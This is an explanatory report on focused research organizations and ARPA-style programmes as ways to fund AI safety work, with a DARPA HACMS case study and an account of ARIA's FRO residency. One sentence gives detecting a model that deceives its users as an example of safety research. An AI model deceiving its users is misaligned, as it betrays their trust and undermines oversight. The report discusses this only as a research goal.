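# Focused research organizations and ARPA-style programmes for AI safety

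## What are focused research organizations and ARPA-style programmes, and why use them for AI safety?

A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit team, run like a start-up and funded for a fixed period to build one public good that removes a research bottleneck. The product may be a tool, a dataset or a working system. An ARPA-style programme is a time-limited set of projects with a single goal. One manager with wide discretion chooses the projects, steers them and stops those that fail, while outside teams do the research. ARPA-style programmes are named after a US defence agency founded in 1958, while the FRO dates only from 2020. Governments and philanthropies have recently begun to try both for AI safety.

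AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. Some of this work is pencil-and-paper theory and some needs dozens of engineers, which matters a good deal for how to organize it.

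### Where the two forms came from

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. On 7 February 1958 the US defence secretary, Neil McElroy, established the Advanced Research Projects Agency, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*. The agency later added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. One of its first projects, the TIROS weather satellites, passed to NASA within a year. Such a handover to a lasting owner or user is called transition, and the agency still works this way. DARPA says its programmes establish proof of concept and other organizations turn the results into products.

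For most public research money, scientists propose projects and a committee of their peers ranks them. At DARPA, by contrast, a programme manager comes up with the idea for a programme, plans it, sets its milestones (results fixed in advance, with dates) and works closely with the funded teams. Managers typically serve less than five years, which creates a sense of urgency, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. Congress gave the agency $4.122 billion for the 2024 fiscal year. Other governments have copied the model, including the UK with its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

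The idea of the focused research organization (FRO) came out of brain science. *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation* (Winn) recounts that researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, most of whom were trying to map the brain, kept running into projects too big for one academic lab and not profitable enough for a company. Two of them, Rodriques and Marblestone, proposed 16 FROs at a total cost of about $1 billion in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (2020), which they wrote as advice to the next US administration. Each FRO would get $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. Each would have a chief executive, a full-time core staff, a concrete design goal or numerical target, and an end date that funders would extend only in exceptional cases.

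The memo also argued that DARPA's model would not be enough on its own, because a single team in one organization can align its members' incentives more tightly than one manager can align those of scattered universities and firms. Rodriques and Marblestone still saw the two models as compatible. An FRO could grow out of a DARPA-like programme, and a programme manager could be the right person to choose which FROs to fund. The US government did not adopt the plan immediately, and philanthropists acted first. In 2021 Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches FROs.

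### The gap between the university and the company

Focused research organizations and ARPA-style programmes are both based on the view that universities and companies can leave widely needed research tools unbuilt for a long time. Universities reward work that individuals can take credit for, so a doctoral student who spends four years maintaining shared software has little to show a hiring committee. Companies are good at teamwork, but they need to sell what they make, and public goods are by definition hard to charge for.

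DNA sequencing is the favourite example of what such a tool can do. Over two decades the cost of reading a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and whole fields grew out of the cheap data. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a lucky mixture of a government megaproject, academic discovery and industrial innovation. Many smaller gaps never get a megaproject. Standing research centres could fill some of them, but Marblestone and colleagues think these centres are slow to assemble a new engineering team around a newly noticed need. They promote FROs but think most science does not need them, and their early survey work suggests perhaps 100 to 200 suitable problems across all the sciences.

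An ARPA-style programme addresses the same problem differently. Researchers stay where they are, and a programme manager coordinates their work. This is useful when nobody knows which approach will succeed, because the manager can back several teams and drop the unsuccessful ones. An FRO makes more sense once it is clear what to build and the difficulty lies in building it.

Ordinary grants are far smaller than either. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, pays for independent research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million contribution to the fund. Large standing institutes are at the other end of the scale. Resolution, a non-profit launched in 2026 by researchers from the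 AI Security Institute and the alignment group Timaeus, aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

| Form | Who decides | Who does the work | Duration | Typical size | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | The funder, usually on reviewers' advice | A university group or other small team | Usually a few years | £50,000 to £1m per project at the Alignment Project | The term runs out |
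| ARPA-style programme | One programme manager | Outside funded teams | Several years | Similar to an FRO, by Rodriques and Marblestone's estimate | The end date, or the manager's decision to stop |
| FRO | A chief executive, answerable to funders | 10–30 full-time staff | Three to seven years | $20–50m | A planned closure or transition |
| Permanent institute | A director and senior researchers | Its own staff | Open-ended | Varies widely; Resolution seeks $100–150m at first | Loss of funding, or a decision by its board |
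| Company lab | The company's executives | Employees | Open-ended | Varies with the company | A change in the company's priorities |

### The argument for using them in AI safety

The case for these programmes starts from the claim that safety knowledge is a public good. If someone finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, and publishes it, every developer can use the method and the finder earns nothing from most of them. Economic theory predicts that too little of this work will be done. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing firms that build on its product. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, and each firm then bargains over its access fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. The provider's training benefits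 every firm, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The model covers lower-impact errors, such as a travel agent's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. The shortfall is presumably larger for catastrophes, since many of the victims would not be customers of the provider or the firms.

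Still, plenty of safety research pays for itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability, the study of how a model works internally and why it produces its outputs. Only 3% were about safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, and none were about the risks of many AI systems interacting. This suggests that the market under-supplies particular kinds of safety research, and funders need to identify which.

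The count is more than two years old and misses unpublished work, so it is a poor guide to what the companies neglect today. There may also be good reasons for some of the gaps. Perhaps few people work on safety by design because it is very hard to make work. Delaney and colleagues warn that their figures alone are not enough to identify promising investments.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Inside a company, safety research also competes for chips with paying customers and with research on stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) puts safety's share at 5%, but this is an assumption in a model, not a measurement of any real company. Direct evidence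 on these incentives was also thin in early 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) relied on theory and on studies of other industries. That report noted that a company's fear of losing its users' trust might instead make it more careful.

Even if the incentives are as bad as feared, an FRO is not necessarily the remedy. Legal liability or a minimum safety standard would change the incentive directly. In Tsoy's model, such a standard raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Outside research leaves the incentive unchanged, and a developer with no reason to adopt a safety tool may ignore it even when it is free. Bengio and colleagues observe in the Singapore document that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.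 Anyone planning a public good for AI safety therefore needs to explain who will adopt it and why.

Another reason to fund work outside AI developers is independence from them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep companies from studying or publicizing findings that would hurt their products. Its examples are mostly lawsuits, such as those alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers. Such lawsuits document alleged harm but are little evidence of whether a company suppressed research. The founders of Resolution have a more practical reason for staying outside. If their research finds only obstacles to alignment, they write, "We might need to yell". They also think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

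Independence is vital for a test that might embarrass a developer, but it matters less for proof-checking software that anyone can inspect. It is also a matter of degree. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund of more than £27 million but has no say in which projects are selected, and outsiders who study the most advanced models need the developers' permission to use them. FROs and ARPA-style programmes are not necessarily more independent than other ways of organizing research, since a tenured professor has more independence than a chief executive whose budget runs out in five years.

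The remaining reason, the need for coordinated engineering, does favour these two forms over a larger pot of ordinary grants. Some safety problems seem to need the kind of work the 2020 memo described, with many specialists working full-time on one system for years without producing a paper or product every quarter. DARPA had already used its model on a related problem, making software that resists hacking, in its HACMS programme. Resolution's founders agree that engineering is needed. They argue that existing non-profits working on alignment theory have not yet changed how anyone trains the most advanced models, and that small ones will struggle to pay for the engineering this would take.

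Resolution's founders nevertheless chose a different form, for reasons that count against both FROs and ARPA-style programmes. They know of no single approach that is highly likely to work, so they want many in one place, where a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. An FRO's team has to know what it is building. An ARPA-style programme can fund many approaches, but its teams work in different places, and the founders fear that groups which exchange ideas only every six months will get through very few rounds before superintelligence arrives. The disagreement is about how much of AI safety is ready for engineering. An FRO is a natural choice when someone can write down what to build, but it is probably premature when the basic concepts are still missing.

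FROs do not yet have much of a track record. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a 2025 interview with the two men who proposed FROs, Marblestone lists achievements including a 27-fold gain in the cost-performance of protein analysis and software that underpins the use of AI in mathematics. Marblestone is the FRO model's chief promoter, and none of the achievements he lists is in AI safety. Rodriques, the other interviewee, calls the model "still an experiment".

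### What the developers already have

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that the money is better spent elsewhere, because the leading developers have the models, the chips and the people. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. Developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. A typical FRO could spend its whole budget without training one such model. Outside researchers may then use weaker systems to repeat work that a company's staff did the year before.

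This objection is largely right for work that depends on the most advanced models. Resolution's founders concede that joining a company would have given them access to models, solved their security problems and let them see how training proceeds. Marblestone and colleagues admit that FROs can also lose recruits to technology companies for some highly paid posts, though they have found good people willing to come. Models whose weights anyone can download help a little. The Singapore document puts them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, which is close enough for many experiments but not for studying behaviour that appears only in the newest systems.

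However, much safety research does not need the newest systems. Although OpenAI has an incentive to stress its own advantages, it says that developers are uniquely placed to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of research. Delaney and colleagues thought universities were well suited even to interpretability research, because developing better techniques does not require the largest models. They advised funders to consider what companies are likely to do anyway and to fund different work.

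That advice is hard to follow because the planners of a multi-year programme have to guess what the companies will be able to do near its end. The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, for example, cancelled its planned machine-learning work in November 2025 after frontier AI had advanced faster than expected.

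## How does a programme manager design and run a research programme?

Safeguarded AI could drop a planned part midway because an ARPA-style programme lets its manager move the money. The manager has the same freedom at every earlier step, starting with the choice of subject. DARPA and the agencies that copy it follow roughly the same cycle. They hire a manager, who finds a theme, writes a plan, picks teams, steers them and tries to pass on whatever works.

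### From a person to a set of projects

ARIA hires programme managers before it chooses research subjects. These managers, called Programme Directors, serve three-year terms, and each builds a programme on their own idea and chooses the projects to fund, according to ARIA's *Our team*. Managers at ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, also serve three-year terms, which the agency can renew, and have wide autonomy to create programmes, according to the US National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

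A short term may attract scientists who would never want a permanent desk job, but designing a programme can take up much of it. ARIA's second group of directors arrived in April 2025, and at least one was still developing a first programme when ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) came out in July 2026. A manager who spends a third of the term on design may leave before the programme produces results.

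A new programme director at ARIA first defines an opportunity space, a broad area that seems ready for a breakthrough. According to ARIA's *How we're working*, the area must be important if the idea proves true, under-explored relative to its potential, and ripe for new people, perspectives or resources to make a difference. Applying these tests takes a lot of judgement. For example, the director has to find out whether an area is under-explored because everyone has overlooked a good idea or because people looked and found it hopeless.

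Programme managers usually test an idea in workshops, where they present a rough version for researchers and possible users to criticise. ARIA also publishes its progress and asks for comments while a programme is taking shape. Small grants can settle questions that discussion cannot, so directors may award "opportunity seeds", which have smaller budgets and less structure than a programme. In 2025–26 ARIA also funded 12 nine-month projects to see how well AI systems could plan and run real experiments, and it designed the funding to expose failures as well as breakthroughs.

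The manager then writes the programme thesis, a public document that states what the programme is betting on and why. DARPA's managers address similar points by answering the Heilmeier questions, a short list about a proposal's aim, novelty, cost, risks and tests of success. A good thesis is specific enough to be proved wrong. If one of its assumptions turns out to be false, the manager has a reason to change course even when every funded team is doing well.

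Next the manager divides the work into technical areas, each with its own objective, so that specialists can bid for the part they are good at. Safeguarded AI, for example, began with areas for tooling, machine learning and applications. The drawback is that one area may depend on another, so the manager must make sure their results work together.

The call for proposals comes next. Outside experts usually review the proposals, but their scores do not bind the manager, which is perhaps the sharpest difference from ordinary grants. Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's internal selection data to examine how managers' choices differed from those of traditional peer review. Managers tended to fund proposals on which the experts disagreed, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers described as "creative". These choices brought no significant loss in short-term performance.

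That is encouraging, since a committee that averages scores will tend to reject a proposal that half its members love and the other half hate. But the finding is limited, because nobody can observe how the proposals that ARPA-E's managers passed over would have done with its money, and because short-term performance is a poor guide to the rare, large successes that are supposed to justify the risk.

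A typical ARIA programme has a budget of around £50 million and 20 to 30 projects, according to ARIA's *Programmatic + Operational Support Partner RFP FAQs from the webinar* (2026). That is roughly £2 million a project. Universities received 38% of the research money ARIA awarded in 2025–26, non-profits 29% and companies 21%, with most of the rest going to public bodies.

### The people around the manager

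A programme director cannot negotiate 30 contracts and keep up with the science alone, so ARIA's directors work with technical specialists. ARIA's *Introducing our Technical Specialists* (2025) describes them as scientists and engineers who help define the research, evaluate proposals and oversee projects. An outside company, the operating partner, supplies further staff who help with workshops, calls for proposals, contract negotiations and questions from funded teams. These staff also run an office that tracks quality and risk across all the programmes. The directors remain the "ultimate decision-makers". This arrangement lets a small agency handle a lot of research. In March 2026, ARIA had 86 staff of its own and £514 million in active funding agreements.

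ARIA now has fourteen Activation Partners, which help funded teams turn research into prototypes, companies and working products. One, the engineering firm Amodo Design, supports more than 55 teams that would otherwise struggle to get hardware built. Another, Convergent Research, drew more than 90 proposals for new UK FROs. ARIA is providing anchor funding for two of these FROs, one in brain interfaces and one in ecosystem resilience. It now combines FROs with ARPA-style programmes, much as Rodriques and Marblestone suggested, though not yet in AI safety.

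Extra staff also reduce a programme's dependence on one person, which is a weakness of the model. ARIA has paused work on a planned programme about collective decision-making because its director is on extended leave, whereas a peer-review panel would probably continue without one member. Safeguarded AI changed leaders more smoothly. Its founding director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann took over. She had helped run the programme as technical specialist since before it began, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

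### Moving money and stopping projects

A manager's bad judgement is harder to deal with than a manager's leave. Part of the answer is for managers to award money in phases, with a scheduled decision to continue or stop (a go/no-go point) between one phase and the next. During each phase, they read progress reports and visit the teams. ARIA's funded teams report every quarter, and in 2025–26 its staff responded to 96% of the reports within 30 working days, a fairly loose standard given that this is nearly half a quarter. ARIA introduced annual evaluations of whole programmes only in that year.

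The contracts have to let the agency change or end projects after they start. A conventional grant largely fixes the sum and the term at the start, and the funder intervenes little afterwards. ARPA-E's staff, by contrast, can end a project or change its budget or timeline. The agency's founding law also requires managers to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to study how managers use these options. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. The projects they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects of the same eventual size. The natural explanation is that managers could tell which projects were struggling, but a cut may itself disrupt a team's work,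 and data of this kind cannot easily separate the two effects.

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research more productive when a funder also accepts high risk at the start. That seems plausible, but their evidence is about how ARPA-E limits its losses. It does not establish that the agency achieves more than it would by giving out the same money as ordinary grants.

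ARIA moves money between and within programmes. According to ARIA (2026), it doubled its investment in Scaling Compute, a programme on cheaper AI hardware, and has planned a second call worth £13.45 million "to pivot funding" in a programme on climate tipping points. It spent £152 million of an authorized £184 million in 2025–26 and says it does not try to use up its limit. This is a useful freedom, since many public bodies hurry to spend what is left before the financial year ends. Slow starts may also explain part of the underspend.

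Several people can overrule a manager, at least on paper. ARPA-E's managers only recommend which projects to fund or terminate, and the agency's director decides. At ARIA, the chief executive and the Board are senior to the Programme Directors. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), between ARIA and its sponsoring department, DSIT, leaves the choice of programmes to ARIA rather than ministers. People with relevant technical expertise decide which projects get money. The chief executive answers to Parliament for the spending and should follow the Board's direction except in very exceptional circumstances.

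Under the same agreement, ARIA needs approval for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", but novel or contentious research does not count as such spending. The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts, and an ethics committee can make recommendations about any programme.

These checks are probably better at catching waste or misconduct than poor scientific judgement. ARIA's Board held four regular meetings in 2025–26 and was overseeing 15 programmes by the end of the year. It will seldom know enough to tell a director that they are funding the wrong team. The fixed term and the published thesis, which outside experts can criticize, may do more to limit the damage from one person's mistakes.

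### HACMS, a programme from start to finish

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) is a good example of the whole cycle because it had a clear goal and a harsh test. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, created it as a programme manager at DARPA to build vehicle software that remote attackers could not hack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that this seemed urgent because researchers had shown in 2011 that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. One method used a song that played normally on a PC but took control of the car through its CD player.

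Attacks like this often exploit ordinary programming errors. The programme was a bet that formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, could rule out whole classes of such errors. People had been promising this for decades, but the tools had recently improved. On the same machine, the best automatic solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve a standard set of logic problems, and the best solver of 2011 took about 40. More important, developers had already built two practical products and proved them correct. These were seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler, which translates program code into machine instructions. Fisher and colleagues write that these two products were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS.

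The managers defined the problem narrowly. They assumed that attackers would know everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but could not physically touch it, and that the hardware worked correctly. They also paired each open experimental vehicle with a restricted one. Every team could work on the open vehicle, and specialists with the right access would then apply the methods to the restricted one. The aircraft teams had a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

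Work on the quadcopter went to teams with different skills:

- NICTA, an Australian research organization that later became Data61, built a new operating system for it.
- Galois, a software company, designed a programming language that prevents common memory errors and used it to rewrite much of the flight software.
- Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota made tools for checking that the parts of the system would work together as intended.

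A separate "red team" of professional hackers tried to break what the other teams built. To set a baseline, it began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. In one attack it took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed the operator's computer. HACMS then ran for three phases of 18 months each, and at the end of each phase the teams had to hand over working vehicles for the red team to attack. The red team also checked that the vehicles still did their job, since a team could otherwise secure a quadcopter by leaving it unable to fly.

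By the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and still had nearly all its original functions. The teams had proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without the right credentials. The red team spent six weeks trying to hack it by radio and failed.

The second phase was harder and more realistic. Few manufacturers can replace all the software in a vehicle, so the teams added an unverified camera program running on Linux, an ordinary operating system, and used seL4 to isolate it from the flight controls. This time the red team had full administrator rights on the Linux side from the start. It destroyed the camera program in mid-flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally and the attackers could not get out of the Linux compartment. The helicopter flew with HACMS software 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot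 noticed no difference in handling.

In the third phase the teams added verified software that kept the helicopter inside a permitted area even if a maintenance worker had loaded malicious code. They also began moving the technology to military users, with studies of ground robots, satellites, weapon systems and other equipment.

Six weeks without a successful attack is strong evidence of security but not proof. The guarantees covered specified properties under stated assumptions, and did not cover jamming, physical tampering or faulty chips. Such assumptions can be wrong. A researcher who tested compilers with many random programs found errors in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. The errors were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware, and his tests found none in the parts the proof covered.

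The other limit was labour. The 10,000 lines of seL4 needed about 480,000 lines of proof, which took 11 person-years to write, compared with two for designing and writing the software. AI systems can now do much of this work, and Safeguarded AI hopes to take advantage of that, but a wrong assumption undermines an AI-written proof as much as a human-written one.

Fisher and colleagues were also describing a success of their own agency. DARPA's reputation rests heavily on such cases and on the network that grew into the internet. People remember these programmes and forget the ones that produced nothing, so famous successes do not show how often the model works. The ARPA-E studies are less vulnerable to this bias because they use internal records that include weak projects. The National Academies identified empowered managers and active project management as important to ARPA-E, but cautioned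 that these features do not ensure success and that an agency without them would not necessarily fail.

### Outside teams and missing buyers

Some people who have tried the model think it relies too much on outside teams. Speculative Technologies (Spectech), a US non-profit that organizes ambitious research programmes, says in its lessons from 2025 that working exclusively with external teams is "severely limiting", a view it had also reached a year earlier. It adds that ambitious research is much easier for an organization that is already doing some, and the same list includes a plan for a physical home for researchers. Both suggest that Spectech wants to do more of the work in-house.

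The complaint makes sense because a manager who sees that one team's best engineer could solve another team's problem cannot simply move the engineer, and the teams have other clients, papers and careers to think about. Rodriques and Marblestone made a similar argument for FROs. Still, HACMS got a university, several companies and a research institute on two continents to build one aircraft. It probably helped a lot that the teams shared a quadcopter and knew hackers would attack the combined result on a fixed date. A programme whose teams produce separate papers has nothing comparable to make them cooperate.

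Transition is harder for agencies that have no obvious buyer. DARPA belongs to a defence department that buys vehicles, and Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would start requiring proofs of correctness. Suppliers would then have to learn the methods and could reuse them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. Even with that advantage, the transition studies they report were mostly early work, far from routine use. Every study produced a report on which HACMS technologies might be useful, and some included a demonstration on part of a system.

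ARPA-E has no such customer for most of what it funds. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) covers a study in which Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 start-ups from the agency's first group of 60 award winners with 1,262 others. They found limited success in moving the technologies towards the market. Goldstein and ARPA-E's managers agreed that the agency was still doing its job of advancing promising ideas, and that other government programmes and market incentives would have to bring those ideas to market. The sample is small and comes only from the first awards, made in 2010, so it may not represent the agency's later work.

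ARIA is in much the same position as ARPA-E. Its Activation Partners are one response, and it is creating the post of Chief Translation Officer to get results into use. One partner's training scheme has helped scientists and engineers found 26 companies, which have raised more than £7.5 million. This approach may work better for a new battery or medical device than for a safety tool that everyone can copy for free. Fisher and colleagues expected full proofs of correctness to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurance required them. A manager who funds safety tools for AI developers faces the same difficulty and cannot impose those requirements.

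## How is a focused research organization built, staffed and governed?

An FRO's founders have to explain who will use their product before hiring anyone to build it. Convergent Research's *Get involved*, a guide for founders and donors, says reviewers spend much of their time on that question. Convergent has launched most of the known FROs, so its practice best shows how the model works.

### Choosing what to build

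Convergent usually starts by looking for a missing tool, whereas ARIA starts with a person. Its staff interview scientists, hold workshops and commission white papers to find out what a whole field cannot do and why nobody has fixed it. One workshop and a white paper cost about $60,000. Marblestone and Gamick found that scientists seldom volunteer suitable ideas, since it makes little sense to spend weeks designing a large project that nobody has offered to fund. Convergent therefore asks scientists structured questions while talking to possible donors.

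It looks for basic capabilities that many later inventions would depend on. It suspected that mathematics lacked such infrastructure, which led it to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Most ideas do not need an FRO. Convergent often hears from professors who want more money for their laboratory's existing work, and from entrepreneurs who want charitable funding for a start-up. It also turns down plans to put 20 excellent researchers in one building to follow their own interests, because such a group has no common product. It discourages direct attempts to solve the biggest problem in a field, and prefers unglamorous tools that would help everyone else solve it. It has ruled out three or four proposals because experts thought they might do too much harm to society.

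Convergent does not fund FROs itself, so an idea that gets this far needs a donor. Convergent helps the founders write a full technical proposal, with milestones and a plan for transition, only if someone in its network seems interested. Outside experts then review the proposal. A good idea can therefore be dropped early because no rich person or foundation is interested in it. Rodriques described this matchmaking to FAS as "somewhat ad hoc" and hoped that government agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation with its planned programme for independent labs, would hold open calls with clear timetables.

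### Founders and staff

Few people have run an FRO, and those who have did not follow a standard career path. The chief executive of E11 Bio, which maps brain circuits, was a graduate student. The head of Cultivarium, which makes tools for studying little-known microbes, had founded a start-up after a long academic career, and the head of [C]Worthy, which models carbon removal in the ocean, had spent ten years at a federal laboratory. Araki gives these examples in *What I did right with Artemis*, an account of an unsuccessful attempt to start an FRO. Araki thinks the best founder is a technologist with start-up experience, because an FRO combines hard science with an unfamiliar kind of organization.

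Marblestone advises assembling a founding team with scientific, technical and management skills, without deciding too firmly who will do what. According to Marblestone and Gamick, some founders struggle to make big decisions quickly, to release results before they feel perfect, or to manage a fast-growing staff. Graduate school rarely teaches these skills. Convergent now recommends that FRO leaders have executive coaches and hire technical and operational managers from industry early. Rodriques also warns about big egos, which he thinks are a particular danger when founders come from academia.

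Many of the staff are engineers on industry wages, doing work that will never appear in a journal. Their employer also plans to close or change form after about five years. Convergent says that if the FRO goes well, its staff will be the world's experts in a new field and will have plenty of job offers, but this is less reassuring if the FRO goes badly. Still, Marblestone and Gamick report that they have recruited former department chairs and people who helped found major corporate laboratories, so the short lifespan has evidently not deterred everyone.

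### What the money buys

An FRO's spending per person per year is its budget divided by the number of staff and the number of years. It is shown here for the bottom, middle and top of Convergent's usual ranges.

| Size of FRO | Staff | Budget | Years | Person-years | Spending per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and short | 10 | $20m | 3 | 30 | $667,000 |
| Middle of each range | 20 | $35m | 5 | 100 | $350,000 |
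| Large and long | 30 | $50m | 7 | 210 | $238,000 |

These sums are much larger than salaries because they also cover equipment, premises, contractors and computing. The calculation assumes a full staff from the first day, which no new organization has. If the middle FRO took a year to grow steadily from zero to 20 people, it would get 90 person-years for its money, at about $389,000 each. An AI safety FRO would have to pay for computing from the same budget, so in the middle case every $3.5 million spent on chips would mean ten fewer person-years of work.

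Convergent tries to raise as much of the budget as possible before launch, ideally from several donors, because stopping to raise money halfway through would disrupt a fast-moving team. A lead donor typically gives $10 million or more. Others can join with $1 million or more, and Convergent suggests they could make these gifts conditional on adequate progress.

Donors who provide all the money up front lose their easiest way of stopping a bad project. Up-front funding may also tempt founders to ignore the outside world, a mistake Rodriques says he often sees. He wants FROs to publish early and to keep talking to funders even when they do not need money. Marblestone and Gamick are looking for ways to start a project with just enough money to tackle its first technical challenges and find out whether a full-sized FRO makes sense. This would make FRO funding more like the phased funding of an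 ARPA-style programme.

### Who is in charge

The chief executive runs the FRO, but Convergent remains closely involved. Convergent Research's *About us* describes the FROs as subsidiaries that receive continuing operational and governance support, a role Convergent calls "mission control". Job adverts in Built In Charlotte's *Convergent Research* describe a legal chief who handles licences and spin-outs, and finance staff who manage payroll and audits for the FROs. A team of 20 scientists and engineers would otherwise have to hire people for this administrative work or do it badly.

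Convergent also sits on the FROs' boards and deals with donors on their behalf. It can hold a team to its most important milestones, help it persuade donors to accept a new plan when the old one no longer makes sense, or guide a change in the executive team. Marblestone and Gamick do not give an example of a leader being replaced or explain how board votes are divided, so it is hard to tell how secure a founder's position is.

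Each FRO has a scientific advisory board and a separate "impact committee", whose members offer advice and introductions that help get the product into use. Outside partners can also save an FRO time. Forest Neurotech, which develops ultrasound brain interfaces, avoided months of work by getting early access to a company's ultrasound chip.

This arrangement gives inexperienced founders someone to turn to, but it makes Convergent both the FROs' supervisor and their main advocate. Closing an FRO early would be awkward. A DARPA programme manager can end one contract and move the money to another team, whereas an FRO's donors gave money for one particular project. Convergent advises FROs to set go/no-go points at which they might abandon a project whose premise has failed. Marblestone and Gamick mention no FRO that has closed this way, which could reflect careful selection or a reluctance to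 stop.

### The residency with ARIA

Convergent's partnership with ARIA replaced much of the ad hoc matchmaking with a competition. Convergent would find and train founders whose projects fitted ARIA's opportunity spaces, and ARIA would fund one or two of the resulting FROs. Convergent's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* suggested a budget of £10–14 million over three to five years. Proposals could come from anywhere, but founders had to be ready to lead the FRO full-time in the UK from the second quarter of 2026.

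Each of the nearly 100 applications included a five-page proposal. Applicants who did well had an hour-long online interview in April 2025 and a day of pitches and workshops in May. Five teams won places on a six-month residency that began in June. Each participant could receive £20,000 for about 20 hours of work a week, equivalent to a full-time salary of roughly £80,000 a year. Convergent ran four or five hours of training a week, and participants spent the rest of the time working on their plans, including by interviewing future users and holding a workshop for their field.

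The teams had little in common scientifically. According to ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation*, one was designing a platform for studying brain connections in disease and another was engineering heat-resistant algae to save coral reefs. Two worked on environmental data, one of them on ecological forecasting. The fifth was developing verifiable hardware for AI safety, which Marblestone and Gamick describe as "hardware-enabled governance systems for AI". Such systems are meant to use chips or attached devices to check or enforce rules about how people use computing power.

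All five teams pitched to an audience in London in December 2025. ARIA's Programme Directors had taken part in the evaluation. According to *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026), their involvement helped convince scientists that the UK was a good place to build an FRO. ARIA chose two teams, Meridial and Echo Labs. Convergent Research (2026) announced them on 21 April 2026, a little under 15 months after its webinar for applicants. They were the first FROs it had launched outside the United States.

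Meridial received £14 million and Echo Labs £7 million. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) explains that Meridial is building a microscope system that can follow connections between neurons in living animals over long periods. Most existing maps of these connections are made from dead tissue, so researchers have to guess how the connections change as an animal learns or falls ill. Echo Labs plans to measure ecosystems on a large scale and use machine learning to forecast their condition.

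Two entries in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) appear to be these awards. Both grants went to Convergent's UK company, Meridial's for 36 months and Echo Labs' for 25. Each is exactly 10% larger than the announced sum, and ARIA does not explain why. The announced sums give Meridial about £4.7 million a year and Echo Labs about £3.4 million. Echo Labs therefore has less money and less time than the call suggested, and it will probably need to raise more within two years. Convergent called both awards "initial", so it may be deliberately trying the smaller start that Marblestone and Gamick want. That start also exposes Echo Labs to the mid-project fundraising they warn about.

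The AI safety team was not one of the two that ARIA funded. Neither organization has given a reason, and five teams were competing for at most two awards, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI safety suits FROs. The residency has not yet produced an FRO for AI safety, although Convergent had named mathematics for safe AI among the areas where it wanted proposals.

### Artemis, an FRO that never got its money

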